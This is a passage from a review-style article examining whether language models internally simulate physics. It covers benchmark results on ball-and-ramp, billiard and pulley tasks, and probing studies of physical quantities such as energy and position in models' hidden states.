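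In the basic test, the model receives a table with the exact position and size of every object. It writes two or three short sentences of reasoning, then chooses one placement, without tools or a second try. This leaves little room to work through the motion in writing, so most of the computation has to happen in the hidden states. The results table gives the percentage of variants solved by random placement and by three models: Qwen2.5-7B from 2024, GPT-OSS-120B from August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from early 2026.

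| Level | Task | Random | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down to Earth | get a ball past a platform to the floor | 8 | 7 | 34.7 | 68 |
| Falling into Place | send a ball over an edge to meet a falling jar | 1 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Basket Case | get a ball to the ground without a basket catching it | 4 | 2 | 13 | 19 |
| Two Body Problem | push one ball into another | 4 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
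| Tipping Point | tip an upright bar against a wall | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Cliffhanger | tip an upright bar off a platform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass the Parcel | set off a chain of events with a ramp and baskets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catapult | drop the red ball on a lever to throw another ball at a target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68% on Down to Earth, far above the 8% for random placement, so it was using the positions in the table. The platform leaves a gap on each side, and much of the puzzle is pushing the ball towards a gap that is wide enough. Chandra and colleagues wrote a function, for agents allowed to use tools, that measures both gaps and recommends a side. A similar rule of thumb could account for many of the model's successes, so it didn't necessarily simulate the fall.

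Success on the level Falling into Place is harder to explain in this way because the ball has to arrive at the right time. Random placement solves 1% of its variants, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solves 33%. This would be a good level for testing whether the model simulates, though always placing the ball a certain distance behind the other one might also solve a third of the variants.

A model can also do worse than chance. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model tested, scored below random placement on all five levels that random placement ever solved. This can happen because a model with a wrong bias repeatedly chooses the same bad area, while random placements cover the whole scene. Such a bias may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved no variant of Tipping Point when random placement solved 3%, but the gap could equally be luck, since it amounts to three successes in a hundred.

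On the last three levels, random placement also scores zero, so working placements are rare. The margin can also be narrow. In one Catapult variant, when the red ball was dropped from a height of −0.5, the thrown ball landed at x = 4.78, beyond the target at 3.50. At −0.25 it landed at 3.29, close enough to succeed, and at 0 it landed at −0.92, behind the catapult. A rough simulation could easily get the sign of such a change wrong, so the models could have been simulating, but not accurately enough to score above zero.

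Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all 50 variants of Catapult, but each reply contained a readable placement, so the format of the answers didn't cause the failures. Chandra and colleagues also gave the 50 variants to a frontier reasoning model at a higher effort setting. It solved none, despite using 287,000 reasoning tokens, or about 5,700 per variant. On 13 variants, it ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

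They also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, on the two levels they consider hardest. The base model solved 6% of one and none of the other. The order in which they list the levels suggests that the 6% is for Pass the Parcel and the zero for Catapult. They say the model failed "zero-shot", their term for a single placement without tools, so these figures are probably comparable with those in the table. When GPT-6 Astra could run experiments and use notes from earlier ones, it solved 100% and 76%.

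This makes it unlikely that the failures are only a weakness of older models. Catapult still differs from pool because there is no known simple formula for where to drop the ball, whereas the ghost-ball formula gives a good angle for an ordinary pot. A model of late 2026 might do well on *PoolBench* and still fail at Catapult, which would suggest calculation more than simulation.

Interphyre could support a sharper test, because a researcher can change gravity, friction or bounciness without altering the scene. On one Catapult variant, the placement that normally works sends the ball just past the basket under weaker gravity. The ball falls short without friction and overshoots when collisions are bouncier. Because each change calls for a different correction, asking a model for a new placement under each setting would show whether its choices follow the physics, as doubling the cloth friction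 would in pool. The zero-shot results don't include this comparison.

### What a missed shot can mean

A miss can come from a bad simulation, no simulation, correct geometry with wrong arithmetic, or rounding. The table shows how each could affect the worked pool example, where the correct aim is −2.06°, and the pattern it would produce over many shots.

| Cause | Effect on the example | Pattern over many shots |
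|---|---|---|
| Bad simulation | The model expects friction to turn the object ball by 3° when it doesn't, corrects the aim by 0.14° and misses by about 4 cm | Errors change with speed, spin and friction, and grow with each collision |
| No simulation and no geometry | The model aims at the middle of the ball, at 0°, and misses by 45 cm | Straight shots go in, and errors grow with the cut angle |
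| Sound geometry, bad arithmetic | The model turns 0.0359 into 0.0395 before taking the arctangent, aims at −2.26° and misses by about 6 cm | Errors have no fixed size or direction, and a written calculation contains the slip |
| Rounding | The model answers −2° and pots the ball, but with the object ball one centimetre higher it answers −1° instead of −1.43° and misses by 11 cm | Errors are at most half a unit in the last digit |

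The causes can also combine. A model might simulate the collision badly and then round the result. It might choose a blocked ball but calculate the angle to it correctly. A badly sampled digit can also spoil a correct computation, but the model would then usually give a different answer if asked again.

*PoolBench* publishes its scenarios and the details of every shot, so researchers could do part of this sorting without running any model again. They could compare each shot's angle with the exact ghost-ball angle, with that angle rounded to the nearest degree, and with the direction to the middle of the nearest legal ball. If most angles matched the direction to the ball's middle, the models were not applying the method in the prompt. Detecting a bad simulation would require new shots that change only the friction or only the speed, to check whether the aim changes too.

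## Tests in which the model predicts or judges an outcome

A language model that chose pool shots by simulating them would need an accurate forward model, which researchers can test separately. They fix the action, show or describe the scene, and ask what will happen. The language model doesn't have to search for a shot or write a very precise angle, which removes several possible causes of failure in *PoolBench*.

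These tests give only indirect evidence about how a model chooses actions. A player can know where a given shot will send the ball without knowing which shot to play. Of the five conditions for internal simulation, prediction tests can address whether the model encodes the scene, updates it and responds to changes in it, but not whether it uses the predicted outcome to select an action.

An inaccurate prediction can also be good enough for choosing an action. If every ball in a simulation stopped 20% short, the simulation would overestimate the speed a shot needs but could still give the right aim.

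### Billiard scenes from a single picture

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BilliardPhys-Bench*, gave models a picture of a table with seven numbered balls. Only the cue ball is moving. An arrow shows its direction, and a number in the corner gives its speed. The prompt states that collisions lose no energy and supplies the law of friction. A physics engine computes what happens over the next 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds, with 200 scenes for each of these horizons. The model answers three questions in separate calls:

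- **Collisions:** for each of the other six balls, will the cue ball hit it? The scoring program compares each answer with the simulation.
- **Walls:** which of the four walls will the cue ball hit? The answer counts only if the whole set is right.
- **Positions:** where will every ball be at the end? A position counts as correct if it lies within one ball radius of the true one.

On a real table, one ball radius is close to the 3 cm margin in the worked pool example, so the position task requires about as much accuracy as a simulation would need to pot that ball.

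A model can calculate many of the answers without following the motion. Until the cue ball hits another ball, it covers a distance of

vt − ½μgt²

in time t, where v is its starting speed and μ is 0.002. At 0.3 m/s it travels 0.81 m in three seconds. If it starts at x = 1.5 and heads straight for the wall at x = 2, it would reach 2.31 if the wall weren't there, so it bounces back to 1.69 (ignoring its radius). The first collision can be calculated too, so only a chain of collisions requires working from event to event.

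The total score weights the first two tasks at 0.3 each and the positions at 0.4. GPT-5.5 leads with 73.58%, followed by GPT-5.4-Pro with 72.29% and GPT-5.2-Pro with 62.34%. The gap between the top two models is too small to interpret. For three other models, the published totals are 1.5 to 2.5 points lower than the formula gives from their published task averages.

GPT-5.4-Pro placed 87.93% of the balls correctly at 1 second and stayed above 60% at 5 seconds. GPT-5.5 did almost as well, and also had the best average on the wall task, 90.34%. Some other models did well on one kind of question and badly on another, as these percentages show:

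| Model | Collisions, average over all horizons | Positions at 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 78.0 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.7 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 80.9 |

### Good positions, missed collisions

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 can apparently predict where the balls end up but not which ones the cue ball hit. This looks like strong evidence against step-by-step simulation, because a simulator must compute the collision that moved a struck ball to place it correctly, and could then report that collision. Wang and colleagues take the difference to mean that some models produce plausible final positions without representing the events that cause them.

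There is a simpler explanation, which is that most of the balls never move. Wang and colleagues chose the friction and the speeds so that about half of the scenes contain a collision. In a scene without one, six of the seven balls stay where they are. If the cue ball hits one other ball, which then hits nothing, five stay put. A model that copied all seven starting positions from the picture would therefore score

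½ × 6/7 + ½ × 5/7 ≈ 79%

if the score is an average over balls. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 81% and 78% at 1 second. A model that also moved the cue ball correctly whenever nothing was in its way would get 86%, nearly the score of the best models, without working out a single collision. Wang and colleagues don't report what copying would score, nor do they score the moving balls separately.

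Copying would also explain the low collision scores if they mainly reflect how many of the real collisions a model finds. The description of the scoring doesn't quite fit this. If every ball counted equally, or if the model had to get a whole scene right, answering "no" for every ball would earn at least about 50%, and a score of 16% would mean that GPT-5.4 predicted many collisions that never happened. However, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro raised fewer false alarms than an older version, missed more real collisions and scored lower, which suggests that the score depends mostly on finding real collisions.

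Wang and colleagues call the tendency to predict no interaction when the outcome is hard to work out "stasis bias". This bias could explain most of the difference between the results on positions and on collisions. A model that assumes nothing will happen does well on positions, because nothing happens to most balls, but it misses the collisions.

The two models did worse on the collision and wall questions than on positions, and switching off the chain of thought can't easily explain this difference. Wang and colleagues allowed it for the collision and wall questions but disabled it for positions, where free text interfered with the required format. However, the prompt for the collision and wall questions called for only a short structured answer, so the models may have done little reasoning there.

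GPT-5.4-Pro, which is GPT-5.4 with a deeper reasoning setting, averaged 78% on collisions, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. Both settings used the same answer format, so the format alone doesn't explain GPT-5.4's low score. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5 used roughly eight times as many tokens as the other models, mostly for reasoning. The difference in scores suggests that GPT-5.4 wasn't already computing the collisions reliably in its hidden states, but it doesn't show whether the extra reasoning text contained a calculation with formulas or a written simulation.

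Qwen3.6-Plus shows the opposite pattern. It averaged 87.39% on walls, where a rough idea of the cue ball's path is often enough to name the right ones. But its 57% on positions at 1 second is well below the score for copying the starting positions, so it must have misplaced many balls that hadn't moved. It may have read the coordinates poorly from the picture.

A model that simulates physics well can also fail a test because it misreads the picture. Only the arrow shows the cue ball's direction. In the worked pool example, misreading the arrow by 1° would turn the struck ball's path by 20° to 30° and put the ball about 20 cm off after half a metre. Even a perfect simulation would then fail the position test, though the model would usually still answer the collision question correctly.

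Accuracy generally fell as the horizon grew from 1 to 5 seconds. This would happen if a model ran a simulation whose small errors accumulate, but also if it copied the starting positions, because more balls have moved at longer horizons. The wall task was a partial exception, since Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82.50% across the horizons but reached 89.54% at 5 seconds, the best score of any model at that horizon.

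### Balls on ramps

The Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT) requires less precision. Each of its 100 pictures shows a ball above a series of ramps with three buckets at the bottom, and the model must name the bucket the ball will land in. Epoch AI's *VPCT* page reports that three volunteers each answered every question correctly. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time. The prompt describes the model as an expert physics simulator and instructs it to reason step by step about gravity, slopes and bounces, so the test doesn't isolate what happens in the hidden states.

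*Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models scored below 50% in April 2025 and that Gemini 3 Pro Preview later led the public leaderboard with 91%. In the paper's own runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96%.

They then turned the buckets upside down, so the ball could no longer fall into any of them. The prompt told the model to answer 0 in that case. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly for only 4% of the pictures. For 87%, it named the bucket that would have been right before the change. It identified every upside-down bucket when asked directly, so it hadn't overlooked the change. The error persisted when they made the scene look realistic.

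Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the model relies on a shortcut and understands physics only superficially. That is fair for the end of the motion, but the 87% result also needs explaining, because the model still worked out where the ball would arrive in most of the pictures. It could have used a rule of thumb, such as following each slope downhill and naming the bucket below the last one, or it could have simulated the ball's path and stopped before the ball met the bucket. The control rules out a simulation that runs to the end of the scene and determines the answer, but not one that covers only the ramps.

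*Pixels to Principles* (2025) reports a similar gap. Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 99.7% on questions about colours, shapes and simple movements in videos, but the models in the study did poorly at judging whether a video was physically possible.

Drawing the path might help a model predict where the ball lands. In *SketchVLM*, Collins, Bolton and colleagues (2026) had models draw lines over the picture before answering. On VPCT, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 89.3% to 96.0% and GPT-5's from 63.5% to 70.0%, although GPT-5 also received a coordinate grid. On a second test, Ball Drop, whose true paths come from a physics engine, Gemini scored 83.8% without drawing and 79.7% with it, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5's score rose slightly, from 66.0% to 68.5%. Another language model, shown only the drawings, could nearly always infer which container the original model had named,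 but the original model could have chosen the container first and drawn a path to fit.

A model can generate the ball's whole motion and still get the outcome wrong. Geirhos and colleagues gave the same VPCT pictures to video generators, which have to show the ball moving frame by frame. Veo 3.1 put the ball in the right place 41.3% of the time, and 59.3% when an image editor had first turned the sketch into a photograph of a billiard ball on wooden shelves. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered in text, did far better. A high VPCT score is therefore weak evidence that a model simulates the physics, since the systems that visibly generate the motion score low.

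Speed would be a better test than slope. Suppose a ball rolls horizontally off a ramp, 20 cm above the next ramp, which extends 30 cm from the edge. The ball falls for about 0.2 seconds. At 1 m/s it travels 20 cm and lands on the ramp, but at 2 m/s it travels 40 cm and misses it. A rule that follows the slopes would predict the same bucket at both speeds.

*DominoBench* (2026) tests whether models can find such a deciding quantity. Its pictures show chain reactions of ramps, ledges, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes, and the model has to predict what happens to people in the scene. Frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved little when the deciding step was pointed out, and barely improved when given the exact geometry as text. They were right about the deciding person in 80% to 92% of cases when the prompt included the deciding calculation and the quantities it needs, including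 speeds, which a still picture can't show. Small open-weight models stayed near chance.

Exact geometry didn't help the models, which suggests that misperceiving the scene isn't their main problem. They can use the relevant quantity but don't produce it themselves. An accurate internal simulation of the scene would have produced it, or at least the outcome that depends on it, without a written calculation. *DominoBench* appeared in November 2026, so its result can't be attributed to old models.

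### Pulleys

Pulley systems allow a similar comparison without pictures. The mechanical advantage is the length of rope a person pulls divided by the height the load rises. If pulling 40 cm of rope lifts the load by 20 cm, the mechanical advantage is 2, and the person needs half the force. Someone could find the mechanical advantage by imagining the rope moving or, for simple systems, use the shortcut of counting the stretches of rope that hold up the load.

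Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, described pulley systems to language models in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams. The models saw only the code, which gave coordinates for ropes, pulleys, weights and supports. In the first of three studies, the models had to estimate each system's mechanical advantage, which ranged from 1 to 5. Robertson and Wolff built 30 systems, some with extra pulleys that redirect the rope without making the load easier to lift. They varied the ceiling height, pulley size and rope thickness to produce 810 diagrams, and presented each one five times. The code also included pieces that weren't part of any system.

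The four models were right in 23.1% to 26.1% of trials, compared with 20% for always answering 3. Their estimates still tended to rise with the true value, which accounted for 42% of the variation in average estimates for GPT-4o and 4% to 18% for the other three.

Robertson and Wolff then examined which features of a diagram, considered together, predicted the models' estimates. The number of pulleys was the strongest predictor for every model. Rope thickness and ceiling height had no detectable effect, and pulley size had a small one at most. Once the other features were accounted for, the true mechanical advantage had almost no positive effect except for GPT-4o, where its coefficient was 0.14, compared with 0.46 for the number of pulleys.

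The models seem to have counted pulleys. This gives a rough estimate because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage, but it fails when a pulley only redirects the rope. Adding such a pulley to a two-pulley system with a mechanical advantage of 2 would raise the count to 3, but a simulation of the rope would still give a mechanical advantage of 2.

In the second study, the models had to say which of two pulley systems had the greater mechanical advantage. One system worked, and the other had the same parts in random places. Both had the same number of pulleys, so counting them couldn't identify the working system. The models chose the working system in 80.7% of trials on average, from 71.3% for GPT-4o to 92.0% for Claude 3 Opus. The F1 score, which combines the share of a model's choices that are right with the share of right answers it finds, was 0.8 out of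 a possible 1.

The models' explanations were less accurate than their choices. GPT-4, for example, correctly chose a working system, but its explanation was that this system had more pulleys, although both had three. The prompt didn't mention that one system might be broken, and the models tended to describe both as if they worked. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models represented the disorder in their hidden states but couldn't describe it.

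The third study replaced the disordered partner of each working system with one that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. A simulation should easily tell the two apart, because pulling the rope in the broken system doesn't lift the weight at all. GPT-4o chose correctly in 55.3% of 300 trials and Claude 3 Opus in 46.3%. The F1 score of 0.46 in Robertson and Wolff's summary is GPT-4o's, and the average for the two models was 0.42. Both F1 scores are lower than the accuracies, probably because answers that called the two systems equal counted as failures.

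GPT-4o's 55.3% is slightly above chance, but Robertson and Wolff found reason to doubt that it reflects understanding. They showed each pair in both orders. A model that understood a pair should choose the working system whether it is on the left or the right, so scores for the two orders should be positively correlated across pairs. Instead, the correlation was −0.28 for both models, which is not statistically different from zero.

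Robertson and Wolff read the three studies as mixed support for internal world models. They think the language models represent a pulley system well enough to pick out relevant parts and notice when the parts are jumbled, but not well enough to follow how they connect. They argued more strongly in an earlier conference abstract, *LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025), which covered only the first two studies. There they presented the results as a challenge to the idea that language models "only" predict the next token. The abstract reports 84% accuracy for the second study, which matches the average of the three models other than GPT-4o.

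The results of all three studies can be explained without assuming that the models worked out how the load would move. Counting pulleys accounts for most of the first study's results, and checking whether the parts are lined up accounts for the second's. Neither method helps in the third study, where performance fell to chance. The first two studies do show that the models extracted a system's parts and rough layout from code, which is some of the input a simulation needs.

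All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and only two of them took part in the third study. A model that earns full marks on an olympiad theory paper may well trace the rope's path in writing and notice that the rope doesn't pull on the weight. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the design remains useful. Robertson and Wolff haven't published the diagrams, to keep them out of training data, so newer models are unlikely to have seen them.

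### Which accounts fit the errors

These errors are hardest to reconcile with a complete and accurate internal simulation, which would have stopped the ball at the closed bucket and left the disconnected weight on the ground. A partial or very noisy simulation could produce almost any of these errors, so they neither rule it out nor support it.

Rules of thumb explain more, because counting pulleys, following slopes and assuming that balls stay put each predict a particular kind of mistake, and the models made those kinds of mistakes. However, the three rules have little in common, and it's easy to invent a rule after seeing the errors. The pulley studies are the most convincing because Robertson and Wolff varied the number of pulleys separately from the mechanical advantage, then tested systems where counting couldn't help.

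If a model maps scenes directly to answers, its answers should drift towards familiar cases. Naming an upside-down bucket fits this, since balls in such puzzles normally land in a bucket. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for numerical answers about motion in more than 3,300 pairs of video and text, and found that they relied more on remembered facts about the world than on the video and the numbers they received. Such a model might give a typical speed for a car instead of measuring how far the car in the video moved. Direct mapping is a weaker explanation for the results of GPT-5.5, which named the right set of walls in about nine out of ten randomly generated billiard scenes.

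Closed-form calculation best explains the billiard scores, especially since the prompt supplied the friction formula and GPT-5.5 used many reasoning tokens. This explanation also fits *DominoBench*, where models did well once someone else had set up the calculation. However, a written simulation could produce the same billiard scores.

The billiard data could separate some of these accounts further. Researchers could group the balls by how many collisions preceded their final position and measure the error in each prediction. A model that copies positions would be accurate for untouched balls but would leave every struck ball at its starting point. A model that applies formulas only to the first collision would also place the first struck ball well, but would misplace any ball it hit. A model that simulates the physics with small errors would become gradually less accurate with each collision.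 Wang and colleagues saved the predicted coordinates of every ball, so this analysis wouldn't require running the models again.

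## Physical quantities in the hidden states

Probes can narrow down the explanations that behavioural tests leave open, because they show what information a network holds before it answers. A network that simulates a pool shot has to represent where the balls are and how fast they move after the stroke, while one that follows a rule of thumb may not need to represent either.

### How to build a probe

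A probe for a ball's speed needs scenes with a known speed, so researchers generate them in a physics engine. They then record the model's hidden state h for each scene, usually at the last token before the answer. The simplest probe is a linear regression:

estimated speed = w · h + b

Here w contains one weight for each entry of the hidden state, and b is a constant. The researchers choose w and b to minimise

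Σ (sᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ|w|²

where sᵢ is the true speed in scene i and hᵢ is the hidden state for that scene. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. It matters because the hidden state of Qwen3-14B has 5,120 entries. With only 1,000 scenes, a weighted sum of that many entries can fit almost any list of 1,000 speeds perfectly, including a random one.

The score therefore has to come from scenes that played no part in the fitting:

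R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The test scenes also have to be new to the probe. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote groups of four physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. Changing the detail noticeably lowered Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in the right answer in half of the 140 groups. They trained a probe to predict which groups were affected, and kept all four versions of each problem together in either the training or the test data so that the probe was not tested on a problem it had been trained on.

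A small neural network can replace the weighted sum as the probe, but it may calculate the quantity instead of finding it in the hidden state. If a hidden state holds a ball's speed along the table and across it, a non-linear probe can square and add them to get the kinetic energy, even if the language model never calculated it. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used both kinds of probe to look for object positions. A much higher score for the non-linear probe would suggest that the hidden states contain the positions, but not in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

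Three controls help to interpret a score:

- **Shuffled labels.** The researchers pair each hidden state with the speed from another scene and fit the probe again. If it still does well on new scenes, something is wrong with the test.
- **An untrained network.** Even random weights mix the input numbers in complicated ways, so a probe can sometimes read a quantity from a network that has learned nothing.
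- **The input alone.** A probe that receives only the words or numbers in the prompt shows how much the network's processing adds.

The last control can make a big difference. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the probe ranked a sensitive group above a stable one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the problems reached 65%. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) re-examined a well-known study in which probes of Llama 2 predicted the coordinates of places from their names with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91. Probes of fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together, reached 0.50 to 0.59.

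### What a high score shows

If a probe does well on new scenes and clearly beats the controls, the hidden state contains the quantity in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) examined cases where adding an answer option to a question about a picture led the model to choose the wrong spatial relation. Across seven models, a linear probe could still read the correct relation in 99.8% of these cases, while probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance.

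Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state. Using a probe, they recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden state with an R² of 1.00, but replacing that energy value with one from another swing hardly changed the prediction. The network could compute the next angle and speed from the current ones without using energy.

A high R² can also hide errors that would ruin a pool shot. If the balls' coordinates have a standard deviation of 50 cm, the typical error of a probe is

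50 cm × √(1 − R²)

so an R² of 0.99 leaves an error of 5 cm. In the worked pool example, moving the object ball by one centimetre changed the correct aim by 0.63°, and the shot allowed an error of about 0.1°. The network would need to know that ball's position to within about 2 mm, which corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.99999. The probe's error includes its own imperfections, so a lower score doesn't prove that the network lacks this precision. But an R² of 0.99 isn't evidence that it has it.

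### Energy in Qwen3-14B

Song and colleagues looked for physical quantities in the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, a language model with no special training in physics. They simulated three masses in a line, joined by two springs, varying the masses, springs and starting conditions between runs. They then prompted the model to act as a physics simulator and gave it the three positions at 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 past time steps.

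The model then had to forecast the next 32 steps. At each step, Song and colleagues supplied the true positions of the first two masses, and the model predicted only the third mass's position. Its forecasts improved with longer histories. They selected 20 successful and 20 failed forecasts from 500 runs. For each, they recorded the hidden states in 11 of the model's 40 layers just before it produced each forecast number.

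The researchers calculated the absolute correlation between each of the 5,120 hidden-state entries and a physical quantity, then looked at the 30 highest correlations in each layer. For kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian (kinetic minus potential energy), these correlations were weak in the early layers, strongest around the middle, and level or slightly lower after that. They grew as the history got longer and were higher in successful forecasts than in failed ones.

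The findings for kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian are not independent, because an entry that follows one of these quantities within a run follows all three. The masses lose no energy, so kinetic and potential energy always add up to the same total within a run. If the total is 1 and the kinetic energy rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the potential energy must fall from 0.7 to 0.3, and the Lagrangian, which is kinetic minus potential energy, must rise from −0.4 to 0.4.

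The pattern also appeared in smaller Qwen3 models, down to 0.6 billion parameters, and the highest correlation rose with model size. The pattern was weaker for a system of four masses, which the model also forecast less accurately. In Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, two other model families, the correlation varied differently across layers, so the peak in the middle layers may be partly specific to Qwen3.

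### From energy to the predicted digits

Song and colleagues then asked whether the entries that correlate with energy affect the forecast. They took the total log-probability S of the digits the model wrote, and calculated for each entry hⱼ

attribution = |hⱼ × ∂S/∂hⱼ|

The second factor is the gradient, which measures how much S changes when the entry changes slightly. If an entry has the value 3 and its gradient is 0.2, its attribution is 0.6, a rough estimate of how much setting the entry to zero would change S.

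They ranked the entries by their correlation with energy and divided them into equal-sized groups. For each layer, they then fitted a line relating the groups' average correlation to their typical attribution. A rising line means that entries more closely related to energy also matter more for the digits.

The line rose most steeply in the middle layers for successful forecasts and was mostly flat for failed ones. It was also generally flat for the position and speed of the third mass, although the failed forecasts had shown strong correlations with its position. Song and colleagues conclude that the model uses energy-related information to forecast, while the information about position largely reflects the numbers in the prompt.

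This is better evidence than a correlation alone, but it isn't an intervention. An entry of the hidden state can carry several kinds of information, and the one that matters for the digits may not be energy. S also measures only the model's confidence in the digits it wrote, so the analysis doesn't show whether a higher energy value would make the model predict a wider swing, as it should. Song and colleagues didn't change the value because it is unclear how to construct a direction in the hidden state that raises or lowers a physical quantity.

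The sample is also small. In every failure, the forecast collapsed to a nearly constant number, so the differences between success and failure may not apply to forecasts that swing too far or too early. Total energy is especially hard to test because it is constant within each run, so 20 runs give only 20 values. The best of 5,120 unrelated entries could correlate with 20 independent values at about 0.7 by chance. Real entries also vary within a run, which lowers that figure, but a chance correlation remains a serious concern.

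To control for chance, the study used random numbers on the same scale as energy. If each of the 640 forecast steps got its own random number, this control was too easy to beat, because the best unrelated hidden-state entry would reach a correlation of only about 0.15. Kinetic and potential energy change smoothly from step to step, and two smooth series often correlate by accident. A fairer control would compare the hidden states from one run with the energies from another.

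Copying could also explain some of the results. *Context parroting* (2025) shows that a simple method that repeats earlier stretches of the data can forecast physical systems better than leading foundation models. A longer history gives such a method more to copy from. To copy well, a network has to find an earlier moment when the masses were in a similar state, and hidden states that help with this search might correlate with kinetic energy. Even a network that calculates the motion can do so without using energy. The small spring-trained transformers described earlier probably calculated each new state directly from the previous position and speed.

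### When the test changes the network

Another way to test whether a network has learned physics is to train it further on a related task and see how easily it learns. Vafa and colleagues trained their orbit-predicting transformer to output gravitational forces, and its poor results suggested that it had not learned Newton's laws. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the extra training damaged what the network had already learned.

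A repeat of the experiment used a network of the same size and compared several ways of reading the force. The test used 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Small non-linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.88 |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 |
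| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 |

Retraining changed the deeper layers most. In the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with a planet's speed and its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the correlations with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues attribute this partly to narrow training data, in which the star had the same mass in every retraining example.

Retraining can also overstate what a network had already learned. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks predicted the next state badly, and linear probes for internal energy reached correlations of only about 0.2. Full retraining raised the correlation to 0.71 because the network learned the quantity during the test.

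Internò and colleagues recommend leaving the network unchanged and fitting a single linear probe that uses the same weights at every time step. They also recommend comparing it with a probe on the raw input and testing it on systems outside the training range. Researchers can then search for a formula that describes the probe's output. For the orbits, this search found a formula with a term proportional to 1/r², as in Newton's law of gravity. However, the formula added this term to a remainder that depended on the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies it by the masses.

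This weakens the case that the orbit network didn't represent force. Liu and colleagues accepted that force hadn't emerged in the network and looked for the cause in its design and training, but Internò and colleagues could read force approximately without changing either. Their result doesn't settle whether the network uses that information. Vafa and colleagues had tested whether it uses Newton's laws when it learns something new, and a network can fail to do so even if a probe can read the force. The 0.91 is also slightly inflated, because Internò and colleagues picked the best layer by its score on the test orbits. Their comparison doesn't include an untrained network.

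The same problem could arise with language models. If researchers trained one on thousands of pool shots and then found speeds in its hidden states, they would learn little about how the model chose shots before that training.

### Scenes described in words

A pool prompt describes one moment, not a series of past positions. The closest probing study is *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, in which An, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, short spatial puzzles. In one kind, the model had to combine statements such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C". In another, it followed a series of turns and named the final heading. In the third, it started from given coordinates and followed a list of moves. The models answered with a single token, so they couldn't work anything out in writing. These are the results in English for the versions trained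 to follow instructions:

| Quantity | Qwen: correct answers | Qwen: best probe R² | Llama: correct answers | Llama: best probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Final heading | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
| Final coordinates | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

Llama almost never answered correctly, but its hidden states held as much information about position as Qwen's. It was right far less often than if it had guessed among a few options, so it probably failed to answer in the required form. In both models, the hidden states that gave the best scores came from layers well before the last.

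An R² of 0.40 leaves an error of 77% of the standard deviation, which would be almost 40 cm on the pool table above. Even this score may overstate what the model had computed. The final coordinates are the starting point plus the moves, so a linear probe could add them up itself if the hidden state held the moves separately. The result for heading is a bigger problem for a simulation account, because simulating a ball requires its direction as well as its position. But the models were small, and following several turns in one forward pass is a different task from computing the direction of one struck ball.

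A network can also handle a physical quantity without representing its size. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. In the close cases they focused on, where one length was at most about 1.6 times the other, the true difference in length explained only 2% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%. A probe might find both the number and the unit in such a model, although the model doesn't combine them into a length.

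A model's hidden states contain some information about a layout before the model writes any of it. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) probed eight text-only models for the two-dimensional layout they were about to produce from a prompt. The probes beat a baseline that used only the prompt's text by 0.16 in R² on average. Producing a layout is closer to choosing an action than forecasting is, because the model determines where things go. But nothing in the layout moves, so the model has no outcome to predict.

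None of these studies looked for the speed of an object or the force on it. Even in video generators, which generate moving images, the evidence about speed is mixed. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports that linear probes can read speed, direction, momentum and gravity in three such models. *RigidBench* (2026), however, found that position and contact were easy to read in the video model Wan but velocity was not.

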